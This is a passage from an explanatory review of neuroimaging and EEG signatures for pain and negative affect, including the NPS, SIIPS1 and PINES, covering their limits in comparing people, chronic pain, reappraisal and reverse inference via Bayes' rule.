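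In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) looked at the whole brain and found that placebos changed activity in several areas related to pain. They concluded that the changes could reflect nociception, or emotion and decision-making, or both.

For detecting distress, the two interpretations differ less than they seem to. If someone comes to see a pain as harmless and it bothers them less as a result, the change in evaluation has relieved their suffering. Their suffering is unchanged only if the pain feels just as bad and they merely give it a lower number. The Prodicaine experiment offers little help here. Participants rated the intensity and unpleasantness of each stimulus separately, but for the typical participant the two ratings correlated at 0.96, so it is hard to tell which one the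 cream changed first.

Either way, a high NPS response is weak evidence that someone is suffering as much as the stimulus would suggest. The self-regulation experiment points to the opposite and more worrying error, where the NPS underestimates pain. People who tried to make their pain worse reported more pain, but their NPS response did not rise. If their reports were accurate, a patient whose dread makes a procedure much more painful could get the same score as a calm patient.

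### A signature for the pain that the NPS leaves out

If the part of pain that the signature tracks poorly has its own pattern of brain activity, researchers should be able to find it by the same method. Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, using scans of 137 people taken during about 6,700 single trials of painful heat. They called the resulting pattern the stimulus intensity independent pain signature-1 (SIIPS1).

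The researchers first removed the variation in pain ratings that temperature and the NPS could explain. Suppose someone rates the same 47 °C heat as 4, 5 and 9 on three trials. The temperature cannot explain why these ratings differ from their average of 6 by −2, −1 and +3. If the NPS response was also somewhat higher on the third trial, the researchers subtract the part of the difference that it predicts. They treat the brain scans the same way, which leaves brain activity that might explain the remaining variation in the ratings.

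Next, they used principal components regression to find the weights that best predicted each person's leftover ratings. They averaged the 137 sets of weights, giving more influence to those that had predicted well. Some of the important areas, such as the insula, also belong to the NPS, but the two signatures' weights within these areas are uncorrelated. Other areas lie outside the usual targets of nociceptive signals. For example, more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and in most of the accumbens predicted less pain.

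The researchers tested SIIPS1 on 46 people from two other studies. It explained 6.7% of the variation in single-trial ratings that the NPS did not, and the NPS explained 6.3% that SIIPS1 did not. Across all six studies, the two signatures together explained about a quarter of the variation. Much of the rest is probably noise, since a single trial gives a poor measurement. When the researchers grouped trials with similar ratings and then averaged 25 trials, the figure rose to 89%. Grouping trials this way is a fair test of the signatures, but it requires pain reports, which a silent patient can't give.

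SIIPS1 did respond to expectation. In one of the test studies, 17 people heard a tone that signalled either high or low pain, sometimes followed by the same medium heat. They rated this heat 5.08 on average after the high-pain tone and 3.42 after the low-pain tone. SIIPS1 statistically accounted for part of this difference, though the result passed only a one-tailed test. In the second study, SIIPS1 accounted for part of the effects of expectation and of feeling in control, but the NPS also accounted for part of the expectation effect. The two signatures therefore don't cleanly separate the body's contribution to pain from the mind's.

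The much larger Prodicaine experiment gives a better idea of how much SIIPS1 adds. The placebo lowered the SIIPS1 response by 0.19 for heat and 0.15 for pressure, on the scale used in the table. Both falls were statistically significant but much smaller than the falls in the ratings. SIIPS1 seems to detect some, but not most, of the relief that the NPS misses. Woo and colleagues put the "1" in the name because they expected other patterns to account for other psychological influences.

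SIIPS1 also cannot show whether people feel placebo relief or only report it. The researchers trained it on the variation in pain ratings that temperature and the NPS did not explain. If some of that variation came from boredom or a wish to please the experimenter, the training would have counted it as pain too. SIIPS1 is probably not just a pattern for giving high ratings to unpleasant things, because neither it nor the NPS contributed significantly to predicting how people responded to pictures of others in pain.

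### Why tracking one person is easier than comparing two

A signature can track changes in each person's pain without showing who is in more pain. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each receive mild and strong heat.

| | Signature response, mild heat | Rating, mild heat | Signature response, strong heat | Rating, strong heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 4 |

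For both Ana and Ben, a rise of 1 in the signature response goes with a rise of 2 in the pain rating, so the signature perfectly predicts changes in each person's ratings. But Ben has an average response of 3.5 and an average rating of 3, while Ana has an average response of 1.5 and an average rating of 5. Anyone who used the signature to compare them would conclude that Ben was in more pain, although Ana reported more.

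Researchers who study changes within people usually subtract each person's average first. Ana's responses then become −0.5 and +0.5, and so do Ben's. The subtraction removes constant differences between people, including differences in how strongly their blood vessels respond, how they use the rating scale, and how much they actually hurt.

Han and colleagues found this pattern in the NPS. The effect was only medium for differences between people (d = 0.49), compared with 1.45 for changes within a person. People's scores were fairly stable over several days, but something other than pain could keep them stable. If Ben's blood vessels always make his responses high, he will get a high score every week.

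Unreliable measurements also limit how closely a signature can match the ratings. If a and b are the test-retest reliabilities of two measures, the highest correlation one would expect between them is

√(a × b)

*Test–retest reliability of laser evoked pain perception and fMRI BOLD responses* found that the reliability of people's pain ratings across two sessions was only 0.66. Han and colleagues found a reliability of 0.74 for the NPS over five days. Even if the signature measured pain perfectly apart from random error, these values would limit its correlation with ratings to about 0.70. This limit is only a rough guide because the figures come from different experiments. Unreliable ratings are therefore part of the trouble with comparing people.

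Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) reported a starker result in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*. They applied painful heat to 101 healthy adolescents and adults, whose pain ratings varied widely. The scans detected the effect of small temperature changes within a person, but the researchers found no brain activity that explained why some people reported more pain than others. They concluded that fMRI may not be a useful objective measure of reported pain. That conclusion may be too broad, given the separate measure of pain sensitivity mentioned earlier, but the result is a serious problem for using a single scan to measure how much pain a stranger is in.

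### The same experiment four weeks later, and in another city

The clearest test of the difference between the two kinds of prediction used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) gave 161 people in Munich 80 brief laser pulses on the left hand. Participants rated the pain from 0 to 100 after each pulse, and repeated the session about four weeks later.

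The researchers measured six features of the brain's response. Three were peaks or dips in voltage shortly after the laser pulse, including one called P2 at about 375 milliseconds. The others were changes in the strength of three kinds of rhythmic activity. They adjusted for the laser's energy, so the analysis concerned differences in pain that the energy could not explain.

People with a larger P2 tended to report more pain. Models based on the EEG, age and gender explained 14 to 17% of the variation between people, and the weights from one session also predicted who gave higher ratings in the other. But the weights explained almost none of the variation among 111 people from a similar experiment in Beijing, and weights from Beijing did no better in Munich.

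Within a person, by contrast, all six features helped to predict whether a pulse would hurt more or less than usual. They explained only about 8% of the variation from one pulse to the next. But the weights from Munich also worked in Beijing, where they explained about 13%, and the weights from Beijing worked in Munich. When the researchers compared each person's average in the first session with their average in the second, the EEG explained 25 to 27% of the variation. They could not test this in Beijing, where people attended only one session.

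Retesting the same 161 people four weeks later can reproduce a chance association between stable traits, because someone with an unusually thin skull or a habit of giving high ratings will still have that trait. Finding out whether the association holds for people in general requires testing a new group.

The Beijing data were an imperfect test, though. The participants were students aged about 21, while the average age in Munich was 40. They received fewer pulses, used a different rating scale and spoke a different language. The experimenters also adjusted the laser's energy for each person. If they gave weaker pulses to more sensitive people, they would have hidden some of the differences that the weights were supposed to predict. Tiemann and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the groups and procedures may have contributed to the failure. Still, the within-person patterns held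 up despite most of the same problems, so these problems probably don't explain the whole failure.

This experiment did not test the NPS, and the EEG features may partly reflect attention or surprise. But its results agree with the fMRI finding that brain measures track changes in one person's pain better than differences in pain between people.

### Pain that lasts

The experiments so far used pain that lasted for seconds. Researchers call pain that continues for minutes or longer tonic, and doctors usually call it chronic after about three months. The NPS has a basic problem measuring either kind because it depends on a contrast between two scans. If a patient's back aches equally during both scans, subtracting one from the other removes the ache's signal.

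Chronic pain may also involve different brain activity. Woo and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks spontaneous pain once it is chronic, and that the strength of this area's connection with the accumbens predicts whose pain will become chronic. In their own experiment, the same pathway accounted for the effect of self-regulation, which did not change the NPS response.

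More activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often goes with less pain in healthy people, but some studies have found that it goes with more pain in patients with chronic pain. The NPS gives negative weights to parts of this area, so worse pain could lower the score in such patients. These studies did not test this directly, but fixed weights risk mismeasuring pain in a brain where an area's relationship to pain has changed.

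Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a signature for sustained (tonic) pain in *A neuroimaging biomarker for sustained experimental and clinical pain*. They produced the pain by applying capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, to people's tongues. Their signature uses functional connectivity, which measures how closely the activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and gives a weight to each pair of regions rather than to each voxel. It can be applied to a scan of somebody lying still, without switching the pain on and off.

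The researchers tested the signature in six studies with 334 participants. It tracked the intensity of tonic pain and distinguished that pain from an unpleasant taste. In two studies of people with chronic low back pain, it also predicted how severe their pain was and helped to tell patients from healthy people. These two studies are the most direct evidence that a pattern learned from experimental pain can carry over to chronic pain. The pattern differed from the one for brief pain, which suggests that a low NPS response is weak evidence of whether someone has a constant ache.

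Connectivity can also reveal lasting differences between patients. *Identification of traits and functional connectivity-based neurotraits of chronic pain* links networks in the resting brain to two traits derived from patients' questionnaires, one about pain and one about emotion. The network measures were stable over several scans, with reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.85. This stability is useful for sorting patients into types, but a measure that hardly changes from week to week is unlikely to show whether a patient feels worse than usual on a given day.

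In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) followed four people through good and bad days of severe nerve pain that other treatments had not relieved. They implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to record from the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Several times a day, for months, the patients made a recording at home and reported how much pain they were in.

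The researchers trained a model for each of the four patients, and the models successfully predicted the severity of the patients' pain from the recordings. The predictions relied on sustained changes in the orbitofrontal cortex. Brief activity during heat pain in the same patients tended to look different, so even within one person, a marker of sudden pain may be a poor marker of chronic pain. Four people are too few to show how common this is, and only patients with very severe pain would accept electrodes in the brain for this purpose.

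### Models trained on one patient

A signature like the NPS applies the same weights to everybody. Woo and colleagues suggested in 2017 that models of individuals might capture what a shared signature cannot, such as how a person's history and memories affect their pain. Tiemann and colleagues make the same case. They suspect that their EEG models explained so little of the variation between pulses partly because people's brains encode pain differently, and a single set of weights averages over those differences. They recommend recording from the same patients repeatedly, and note that EEG is cheap enough to use at home.

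To build a personal model, researchers record one patient's brain activity on many occasions and collect a pain report each time. They fit the model's weights to some sessions and test them on others, preferably later ones. Because the model only has to work for this patient, differences between people don't matter, and the model can use features of brain activity that are specific to the patient.

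Over those weeks, the patient may also sleep badly, take more medication and feel low on days when the pain is worse. A model that detects poor sleep could therefore predict the pain reports quite well until the patient sleeps badly for some other reason. Researchers can test for this by recording on days when worse pain and poor sleep don't coincide, but only if the patient has enough such days.

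A personal model also needs many pain reports from the person it is for. Someone with a disease that will eventually take away speech could train one in advance, but a newborn or an adult who has never been able to describe pain could not. Even a model trained in advance is fitted to the brain as it was during training. If a stroke later changes that brain, the weights may no longer apply, and the patient may be unable to give the new reports needed to check them.

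## Decoders of negative affect

Affect decoders are meant to measure a broader range of unpleasant feelings than a pain signature can, including grief, dread and disgust. Researchers build them much as they built the NPS, except that volunteers rate how bad a stimulus makes them feel rather than how much it hurts. The stimulus is usually a photograph, a sound or a film clip.

Using photographs makes it harder to know what the weights reflect. An experimenter can turn up a heated plate by one degree and change little else, but photographs can't be adjusted this way. A picture of a car crash upsets people more than a picture of a chair, but it also shows bodies and blood, holds their attention and takes longer to make sense of. Weights that responded only to injured bodies would predict the ratings quite well, even in new volunteers, as long as they saw similar pictures. Cross-validation therefore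 does not solve this problem if it tests the decoder on new people with the same pictures.

### PINES

Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, presented the Picture Induced Negative Emotion Signature (PINES), which other researchers still use. They scanned 182 adults who looked at 30 photographs, half of them negative, and rated from 1 to 5 how negative each one made them feel. They averaged each person's scans at each rating, which gave up to five brain maps each. They then used LASSO-PCR, the method behind the NPS, to fit weights to the maps of 121 people, and kept the other 61 for testing. Unlike the NPS, PINES has weights across the whole brain.

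In the test group, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92 within each person. In a forced-choice test, PINES always identified the more negative of two maps when their ratings were 5 and 1, and it was right for 91% of people when the ratings were 5 and 3. With a threshold set where the two kinds of error balanced, its sensitivity and specificity for separating 5 from 1 were both above 93%, though this covers only the 47 people who had used both ends of the scale. Averaging across photographs also helped, as the correlation for single photographs was 0.66 in the training group, again using weights fitted to other people.

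Chang and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for each person, as some pain researchers now recommend. These personal decoders did worse than PINES, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers attribute this to the amount of data, because one person's few dozen trials produce noisy weights, while PINES pools the trials of more than a hundred people. Personal decoders may eventually outperform PINES, but a single scanning session per person is apparently not enough.

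PINES seems to do more than detect gruesome pictures, although visual processing clearly contributes. Part of the visual cortex alone separated the highest from the lowest ratings with 83% accuracy, but when the researchers retrained PINES without the occipital lobe, where most visual processing takes place, it was almost as accurate. PINES also predicted which of the 15 negative photographs upset people more (a correlation of 0.67), which a detector that only separated negative from neutral scenes could not do. Another main concern was that most of the negative photographs showed people and most of the neutral ones did not. The researchers checked the exceptions, and PINES did not seem to depend on whether people were in the picture.

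These checks make a purely visual explanation unlikely. They don't rule out attention as an explanation, because more upsetting photographs usually hold attention better, and brain areas outside the occipital lobe also respond to increased attention.

Chang and colleagues then compared PINES with the NPS, using the 61 test volunteers and 28 people from an experiment with painful heat. The two sets of weights were almost completely uncorrelated, even within the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, where both signatures have positive weights. PINES separated strong negative emotion from strong pain with 93% accuracy, and the NPS did so with 89%. PINES separated strong pain from mild pain with 61% accuracy, which was not reliably better than chance. The NPS response was highest for the least negative photographs.

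The researchers conclude that PINES does not respond to pain, although within people the PINES response correlated with pain ratings at 0.64 on average. Any rise in the response was too small or too inconsistent to detect with a threshold.

This separation is good evidence that PINES measures more than general arousal, which pain also causes. But it is a serious gap in a measure of distress, because pain is a form of negative affect and a general decoder of negative affect should respond strongly to it. PINES measures only how bad people feel about pictures.

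### A common pattern for pain, sounds and pictures

In 2022, Wager's group looked for what different unpleasant experiences have in common. They gave 55 healthy people painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four levels of intensity. After each of the 96 stimuli, participants rated how much they wanted to avoid experiencing it again. Because the question was always the same, the researchers could compare painful heat directly with an unpleasant sound.

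The researchers used partial least squares regression. Unlike principal components regression, this method uses the ratings from the start to find groups of voxels that vary with them. It can also fit several patterns at once, in this case a common one and one for each of the four types of stimulus. If someone rates a sound 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the target is 0.3 for the common and sound patterns and 0 for the heat, pressure and picture patterns. The targets of 0 push the weights of those three patterns away from activity that sounds also produce.

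The table gives the average correlation within each person between predicted and actual ratings, using weights fitted to other people.

| Stimulus | Common pattern | Pattern for that stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Painful pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Unpleasant sounds | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Unpleasant pictures | 0.49 | 0.64 |

With a couple of exceptions, the specific patterns did not predict ratings of the other stimuli. Their most important voxels were mainly in sensory areas, such as the visual cortex for pictures. The common pattern's most important voxels were in areas such as the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the amygdala. The patterns also worked in several hundred people from other studies. The researchers tested the patterns with pleasant pictures, among other tests, and found that they tracked negative affect rather than general arousal.

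Wager's group also estimated that the common and specific patterns together explained 68 to 86% of the variation in ratings, in roughly equal parts. These percentages are probably much too high, because they seem to come from a separate regression for each person and stimulus, with only four averaged ratings in each. With four data points, two predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain two thirds of the variation on average, each adding about a third. The correlations in the table don't have this problem, because an unrelated predictor's average correlation would be close to zero.

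Because a common pattern responds to pain as well as to other unpleasant experiences, it would fill the gap that PINES leaves. It is also less likely to depend on features of the stimulus. Heat on the skin and a horrible noise share no colours, shapes or pitches, so a pattern that predicts the ratings of both must reflect something else in the brain's response, though this could still be the urge to make the stimulus stop rather than the feeling itself.

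The question about avoidance measures some kinds of distress better than others. Somebody who enjoys the burn of chilli would presumably give it a low rating, which is correct if they aren't distressed. But a mourner may not want to avoid thinking about the person who died, however much it hurts, so their rating could be low too. The experiment also used only brief stimuli from outside the body, so it provides little evidence about misery that has no immediate trigger.

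### Fear, disgust and sadness

Other researchers have built decoders for single emotions. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* (Zhou et al., 2021) describes a decoder trained on 67 people who rated how much fear they felt while looking at photographs. Gan and colleagues (2024) did the same for disgust with 78 people. In both studies, the activity that predicted the ratings was spread widely across the brain, with no single fear or disgust centre.

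Zhou and colleagues showed that their pattern differs from the brain's response to a conditioned threat, which is a harmless signal that has come to predict something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. The distinction matters because a body can react to danger without the person feeling afraid, much as nociception can occur without pain. Gan and colleagues tested whether their decoder depended on the photographs. It also worked for unpleasant tastes and for unfair offers in a bargaining game, neither of which involves looking at anything disgusting. These results are stronger evidence than tests on new people with similar pictures that the decoder doesn't just detect visual features.

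Single-emotion decoders could show what kind of distress someone is in, but even a set of them would miss any emotion that none was trained to detect. A decoder may also fail to measure the emotion it is named after. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* (2021) combined three experiments in which women looked at negative and neutral pictures. The PINES response was much higher for the negative pictures (d = 2.07), but the response of a sadness signature was slightly lower (d = −0.23). Unless the neutral pictures made the women sadder, that signature did not measure sadness in these experiments.

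### Reappraisal raises the score

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently to change how it feels, for example by telling oneself that an injured man in a photograph will recover. It is central to cognitive behavioural therapy. If reappraisal makes someone feel better, a negative-affect decoder's response should fall.

Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, tested this as part of a consortium that collected 40 fMRI datasets. They tested the decoders on the four largest, which included 730 people in total. PINES had been trained on one of the four, so they tested it on the other three, which included about 550 people. Participants either just looked at negative pictures or tried to reappraise them.

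The PINES response was higher for negative pictures than for neutral ones (d = 0.69), as expected. When people reappraised the negative pictures, the response rose slightly further (d = 0.15), although it should have fallen. A clinician who relied on PINES to check whether a patient's coping technique was working would conclude that the technique made things slightly worse.

Whether PINES was wrong depends on how the participants felt. The researchers asked them, but the article focuses on differences in relief between people and does not give the average change. People usually report feeling better after reappraisal, and Sicorello and colleagues treat the rise as contrary to the expected reduction in negative affect. They also found no sign that PINES tracked differences in relief between people. Its correlation with the change in ratings was close to zero, and the data favoured no association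 by odds of more than 11 to 1.

The most likely explanation is that reappraisal takes effort, because people have to keep examining the picture, interpret it and put a new story into words. Chang and colleagues had trained PINES on people who only looked at pictures, so the training did not separate feeling bad from thinking hard about something bad. The consortium suggests a similar explanation for the amygdala, whose activity also did not fall. A picture may feel less negative after reappraisal but remain just as important to the viewer.

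The participants may also have given lower ratings because they knew what the experimenters hoped for, without feeling any better while the picture was on the screen. The same doubt applied to the placebo experiments. But a wish to please the experimenters does not explain why the PINES response went up.

One decoder was meant to detect reappraisal, but its response changed more when a negative picture replaced a neutral one (d = −0.41) than when people started to reappraise (d = 0.30). It seems to respond to the emotion at least as much as to the attempt to control it.

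### Back pain, a screech and a sore thumb

The common pattern has failed in a different way. *Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain* (Panzel, Büchel and colleagues, 2026) compared 142 people with chronic back pain to 51 without it. In the scanner, participants heard a knife scraping across glass, at 84 or 97 decibels, and felt a plastic piston press on their left thumbnail. They rated how unpleasant each stimulus was from 0 to 100.

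The patients found both the sound and the pressure more unpleasant than the other participants did, by about one standard deviation for the sound and 0.49 to 0.66 for the pressure. If the common pattern measured unpleasantness, its response should have been higher in the patients in both cases. It was higher for the sound, by 0.30 to 0.39 standard deviations, but lower for the pressure, by 0.50 at the stronger setting.

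The patients said that the pressure was more unpleasant, but the pattern indicated the opposite. Panzel and colleagues did not expect this, and they point out that pressing on a thumbnail is imprecise, since thumbs differ in size, nails differ in thickness, and people may have moved their hands. But such imprecision should mostly blur a difference between two groups rather than reverse it. Weak blood responses in the patients can't explain the result either. The researchers divided the signature's weighted sum by the overall size of the brain map, so halving all the activity would leave the score unchanged.

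Constant back pain could also have affected the comparison, because the patients were probably already uncomfortable before the piston touched them. But they were just as uncomfortable before the sound, and the difference for the sound was in the expected direction. The reversal might be due to chance, since the P value was 0.02 and the researchers ran many tests. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to use the common pattern to decide which of two people finds something more unpleasant.

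The ratings identified the patients better than the brain data did. Given a random patient and a random pain-free person, a classifier using the ratings gave the patient the higher score 76% of the time. A classifier using the brain data did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the result.

### People who feel bad most of the time

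A decoder's output can match every rating in an experiment and still fail to detect a person's misery. In *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting*, Bogaerts, Van Den Houte and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 healthy women and 30 women with fibromyalgia or irritable bowel syndrome. Doctors call these conditions functional somatic syndromes because they can cause severe symptoms that no organic cause explains. The women viewed blocks of negative, neutral and positive pictures and rated their negative emotions and physical symptoms after each block.

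Negative pictures raised the PINES response strongly compared with neutral ones, and by about the same amount in both groups. The women also reported feeling worse with negative pictures, again by about the same amount in both groups. But the patients reported more negative affect whichever pictures they were looking at. The PINES comparison could not detect this difference, because subtracting the response to neutral pictures removes the effect of a constant low mood or a constant backache.

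The NPS response did differ between the groups, although neither received a painful stimulus. Bogaerts and colleagues infer that the patients' brains process negative feelings as if they were bodily harm. This idea has some support, because the patients reported a larger increase in physical symptoms after the negative pictures. However, their average NPS response to negative pictures, compared with neutral ones, was close to zero. The groups differed because the response fell in the healthy women, so the difference is weak evidence that the signature detected pain in the patients.

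Researchers have also looked for lasting unhappiness directly, by testing whether people who tend to feel bad respond more strongly to unpleasant pictures. Sicorello, Gianaros and colleagues (2026), in *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions*, preregistered such a test, committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used questionnaires and scans from 338 people who viewed emotional scenes and 424 who viewed faces. They found no clear association between neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions, and the responses of any of five decoders, including PINES and the fear decoder of Zhou and colleagues.

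People with high neuroticism also did not report feeling worse about the negative scenes, relative to neutral ones (a correlation of 0.03), so the decoders were not missing a difference that the participants had reported. Reactions to seeing a stranger's misfortune for a few seconds are a poor measure of how much someone suffers in daily life.

Sicorello and colleagues also trained new decoders on the same people, which predicted changes in how a person felt during the experiment with an average correlation of 0.88. To predict differences between people, they tried 1,176 models of 14 traits and moods, and none exceeded a correlation of about 0.30. One narrower trait, vulnerability to stress, was somewhat predictable, with a correlation of 0.19 in 102 held-out people. The pattern that predicted it relied most on brain areas involved in vision and movement, and had almost nothing in common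 with the five existing decoders. The brain activity that tracks vulnerability to stress may therefore be quite different from the activity that tracks how bad someone feels at a given moment.

The emotion regulation consortium found one reason why it is difficult to compare people. In two of its samples, more than 90% of the variation in ratings of negative pictures was between trials within the same person, while about 60% of the variation in amygdala activity was between people. Much of this variation between people is probably not emotional, because someone with a strong response in one part of the brain tended to have strong responses nearly everywhere. The same was true in 18 other studies of pain, negative emotion and mental effort. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that blood vessels may be part of the cause, and note that subtracting one condition from another does not remove the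 effect.

### Does an emotion have a brain pattern?

Some psychologists doubt that there is a consistent pattern for a decoder to find. Lisa Feldman Barrett, of Northeastern University, argues in her theory of constructed emotion that the brain assembles each instance of an emotion to suit the situation, using general processes such as memory, attention and monitoring of the body. Fear of a spider and fear of failing an exam may then have little in common in the brain, even though people call both fear. She also argues that the brain can produce the same result in many ways, which biologists call degeneracy.

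Barrett and her colleagues object to the conclusion that an accurate decoder has found the brain state for an emotion, though they don't dispute that decoders predict accurately. An invented example with two-voxel brains illustrates the objection. The decoder gives each voxel a weight of 0.5. When Ana is afraid, her activity is 2 in the first voxel and 0 in the second. When Ben is afraid, his is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Both get a score of 1, so the decoder detects fear in both. But they have no active voxel in common, and the average of their patterns, 1 in each voxel, occurs in neither of them.

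The people who build decoders agree with some of this. Chang and colleagues divided the main regions of PINES into nine networks and found that they could remove any one network and still separate high from low ratings with more than 80% accuracy. They regard this as broadly consistent with theories like Barrett's, because no single system was necessary or sufficient. The two sides disagree about how much the pattern varies between people and between occasions. Neither argues that the brain has a single fear centre.

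The builders have good evidence that people's brains produce negative emotion in similar ways. The PINES response rose with negative emotion in all 182 participants, and PINES predicted people's ratings better than decoders trained on their own brains. If each brain produced negative emotion in its own way, a pattern derived from other people's brains should not have worked so well. Sicorello and colleagues make a similar argument for the consortium. They accept that degeneracy may help explain why brain measures are so poor at comparing people. But they argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because decoders trained on one group also work in new groups, including patients, so people's brains must have a good deal in common.

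The weights that Chang and colleagues fitted to individual participants had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the weights of PINES. Barrett could take this as a sign that people's brains really do differ, but Chang and colleagues attribute it to noise, which is plausible given how few trials each person had. Scanning the same people for many hours would help to decide between these explanations, because it would average out the noise without removing real differences.

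People may also show the same pattern because they are all doing the same task. In most of these experiments they lie still, look at photographs, often from the same standard collection, and press a button to rate them. A pattern that works under those conditions might not be present when someone is lying awake worrying about money. The common pattern and the disgust decoder are the best evidence against this objection so far, since both work for more than one kind of experience, but all of those experiences were brief and caused by an experimenter.

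If Barrett is right, a decoder that had been accurate for years could completely fail to detect someone's distress, because that person's brain produced it in a way that was rare among the people in the training data. The decoder would give that person a low score, as it would for somebody who felt fine.

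## False alarms, misses and brains unlike the training population

A signature can give a high score to someone who isn't in pain and a low score to someone who is. How much to trust a score depends on how likely pain was, given what was known before the scan, and on whether something else could explain the score.

### From a reading to a conclusion

In an experiment, researchers cause pain and look at the brain activity that follows. Someone who uses a signature as a test instead infers pain from the activity, which is called reverse inference. This can be sound, but its reliability depends on how often the same activity occurs without pain and on how common pain is among the people tested.

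Bayes' rule combines these facts. If the base rate is the share of tested people who are in pain, then

P(pain, given a positive reading) = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The probability that a person who tests positive is in pain equals the share of people who are in pain and test positive, divided by the share who test positive for any reason.

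When Wager and colleagues compared painful heat with photographs of an ex-partner, the NPS had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 73%. If 1,000 people took a test with those figures and 500 of them were in pain, it would detect 425 of the 500 and raise a false alarm for 135 of the others. Of the 560 people who tested positive, 76% would be in pain. Wager and colleagues report the same percentage because their data contained equal numbers of painful and non-painful cases.

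If only 100 of the 1,000 are in pain, the test detects 85 of them and raises a false alarm for 243 of the other 900. Only 85 of the 328 people who test positive, or 26%, are then in pain, even though the test's detection and false alarm rates are the same as before.

| Share of tested people in pain | In pain, among those who test positive | In pain, among those who test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 2% |
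| 50% | 76% | 17% |
| 90% | 97% | 65% |

The last row might describe a ward of patients who have just had major surgery. Nearly two thirds of those who tested negative would still be in pain. Tim Salomons, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading, warns in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the most dangerous use of brain imaging would be to rule out pain.

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a positive reading multiplies the odds of pain by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.85 / 0.27, or about 3.1. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3.1 to 9, a probability of 26%, as in the table. A second positive scan might not multiply the odds by 3.1 again, because if the first was a false alarm with a lasting cause, such as unusually responsive blood vessels, the second would probably be one too.

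The false alarm rate of 27% also comes from one group of people looking at one kind of photograph. An unresponsive patient might be short of breath or startled by an alarm. The right false alarm rate for that patient is an average over all the non-painful states they could be in, weighted by how likely each one is. If the most likely of these states raises the score as often as pain does, a positive reading barely changes the odds that the patient is in pain.

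### Activity that follows salience

Many researchers have based reverse inferences on whole brain regions rather than signatures. They call the regions that reliably respond to painful stimuli the "pain matrix", which usually includes the thalamus, the insula, the somatosensory cortices and the anterior cingulate cortex. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* recounts that researchers have concluded from activity in these regions that minimally conscious patients can feel pain.

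Legrain, Mouraux, Iannetti and colleagues argue that much of the brain activity seen during pain reflects salience, which is how strongly something captures attention. Pain is nearly always salient, so comparing a painful stimulus with a mild one does not separate pain from salience. In 2011, Mouraux and colleagues compared painful stimuli with non-painful stimuli in several senses. According to *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli*, both kinds activated similar regions, and the strength of the activity largely followed how salient people found the stimulus, whichever sense it involved.

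*Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* compared pain with touch and similarly found that activity in most of the usual pain regions rose with how intense a stimulus felt, whether or not it hurt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex is an especially poor sign of pain. Neuroscientists have also linked the region to attention, working memory and handling conflicting information, and only a small minority of the neurons in its upper part respond to pain.

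Some regions may still respond more to pain than to anything else. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* makes this claim about a fold of cortex next to the insula. *The Human Operculo-Insular Cortex Is Pain-Preferentially but Not Pain-Exclusively Activated* makes a more cautious claim about the same area. By Bayes' rule, activity that is more common with pain than without it raises the odds of pain, but only activity that never occurs without pain would prove it. In 2015, two research groups each claimed to have found a region specific to pain, and other researchers published rebuttals of both claims.

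### Felt pain and observed pain

Tor Wager accepts that activity in the pain matrix is not specific to pain, but argues that certain patterns of activity within it are, as the breakup experiment suggested.

Seeing someone else get hurt is a good test of this reply, because it activates some of the same regions as being hurt, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) scanned 28 people in two conditions. In one, they felt heat of 46, 47 or 48 °C on the left forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined that the injuries were happening to them. On average, they rated the two kinds of pain as equally intense.

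The NPS response was higher for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest in all 28 people. But it was higher for photographs of the worst injuries than for those of the mildest in only 32% of people, so it did not track observed pain. The researchers then trained a second signature on the ratings of the photographs. It separated the worst injuries from the mildest in everyone, but did not reliably separate strong heat from mild heat. The two signatures' weights were not positively correlated, even within the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

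In a separate experiment, the NPS response was higher in all 15 participants when they received electric shocks to the ankle than when they watched others in pain.

Krishnan and colleagues use these results to answer the salience argument. If both signatures mainly measured attention or arousal, intensifying either experience should have raised both scores, but each score rose with only one of the experiences. This is a good argument against a single, general salience signal, but the NPS could still respond to salient events in a person's own body, whether or not they hurt.

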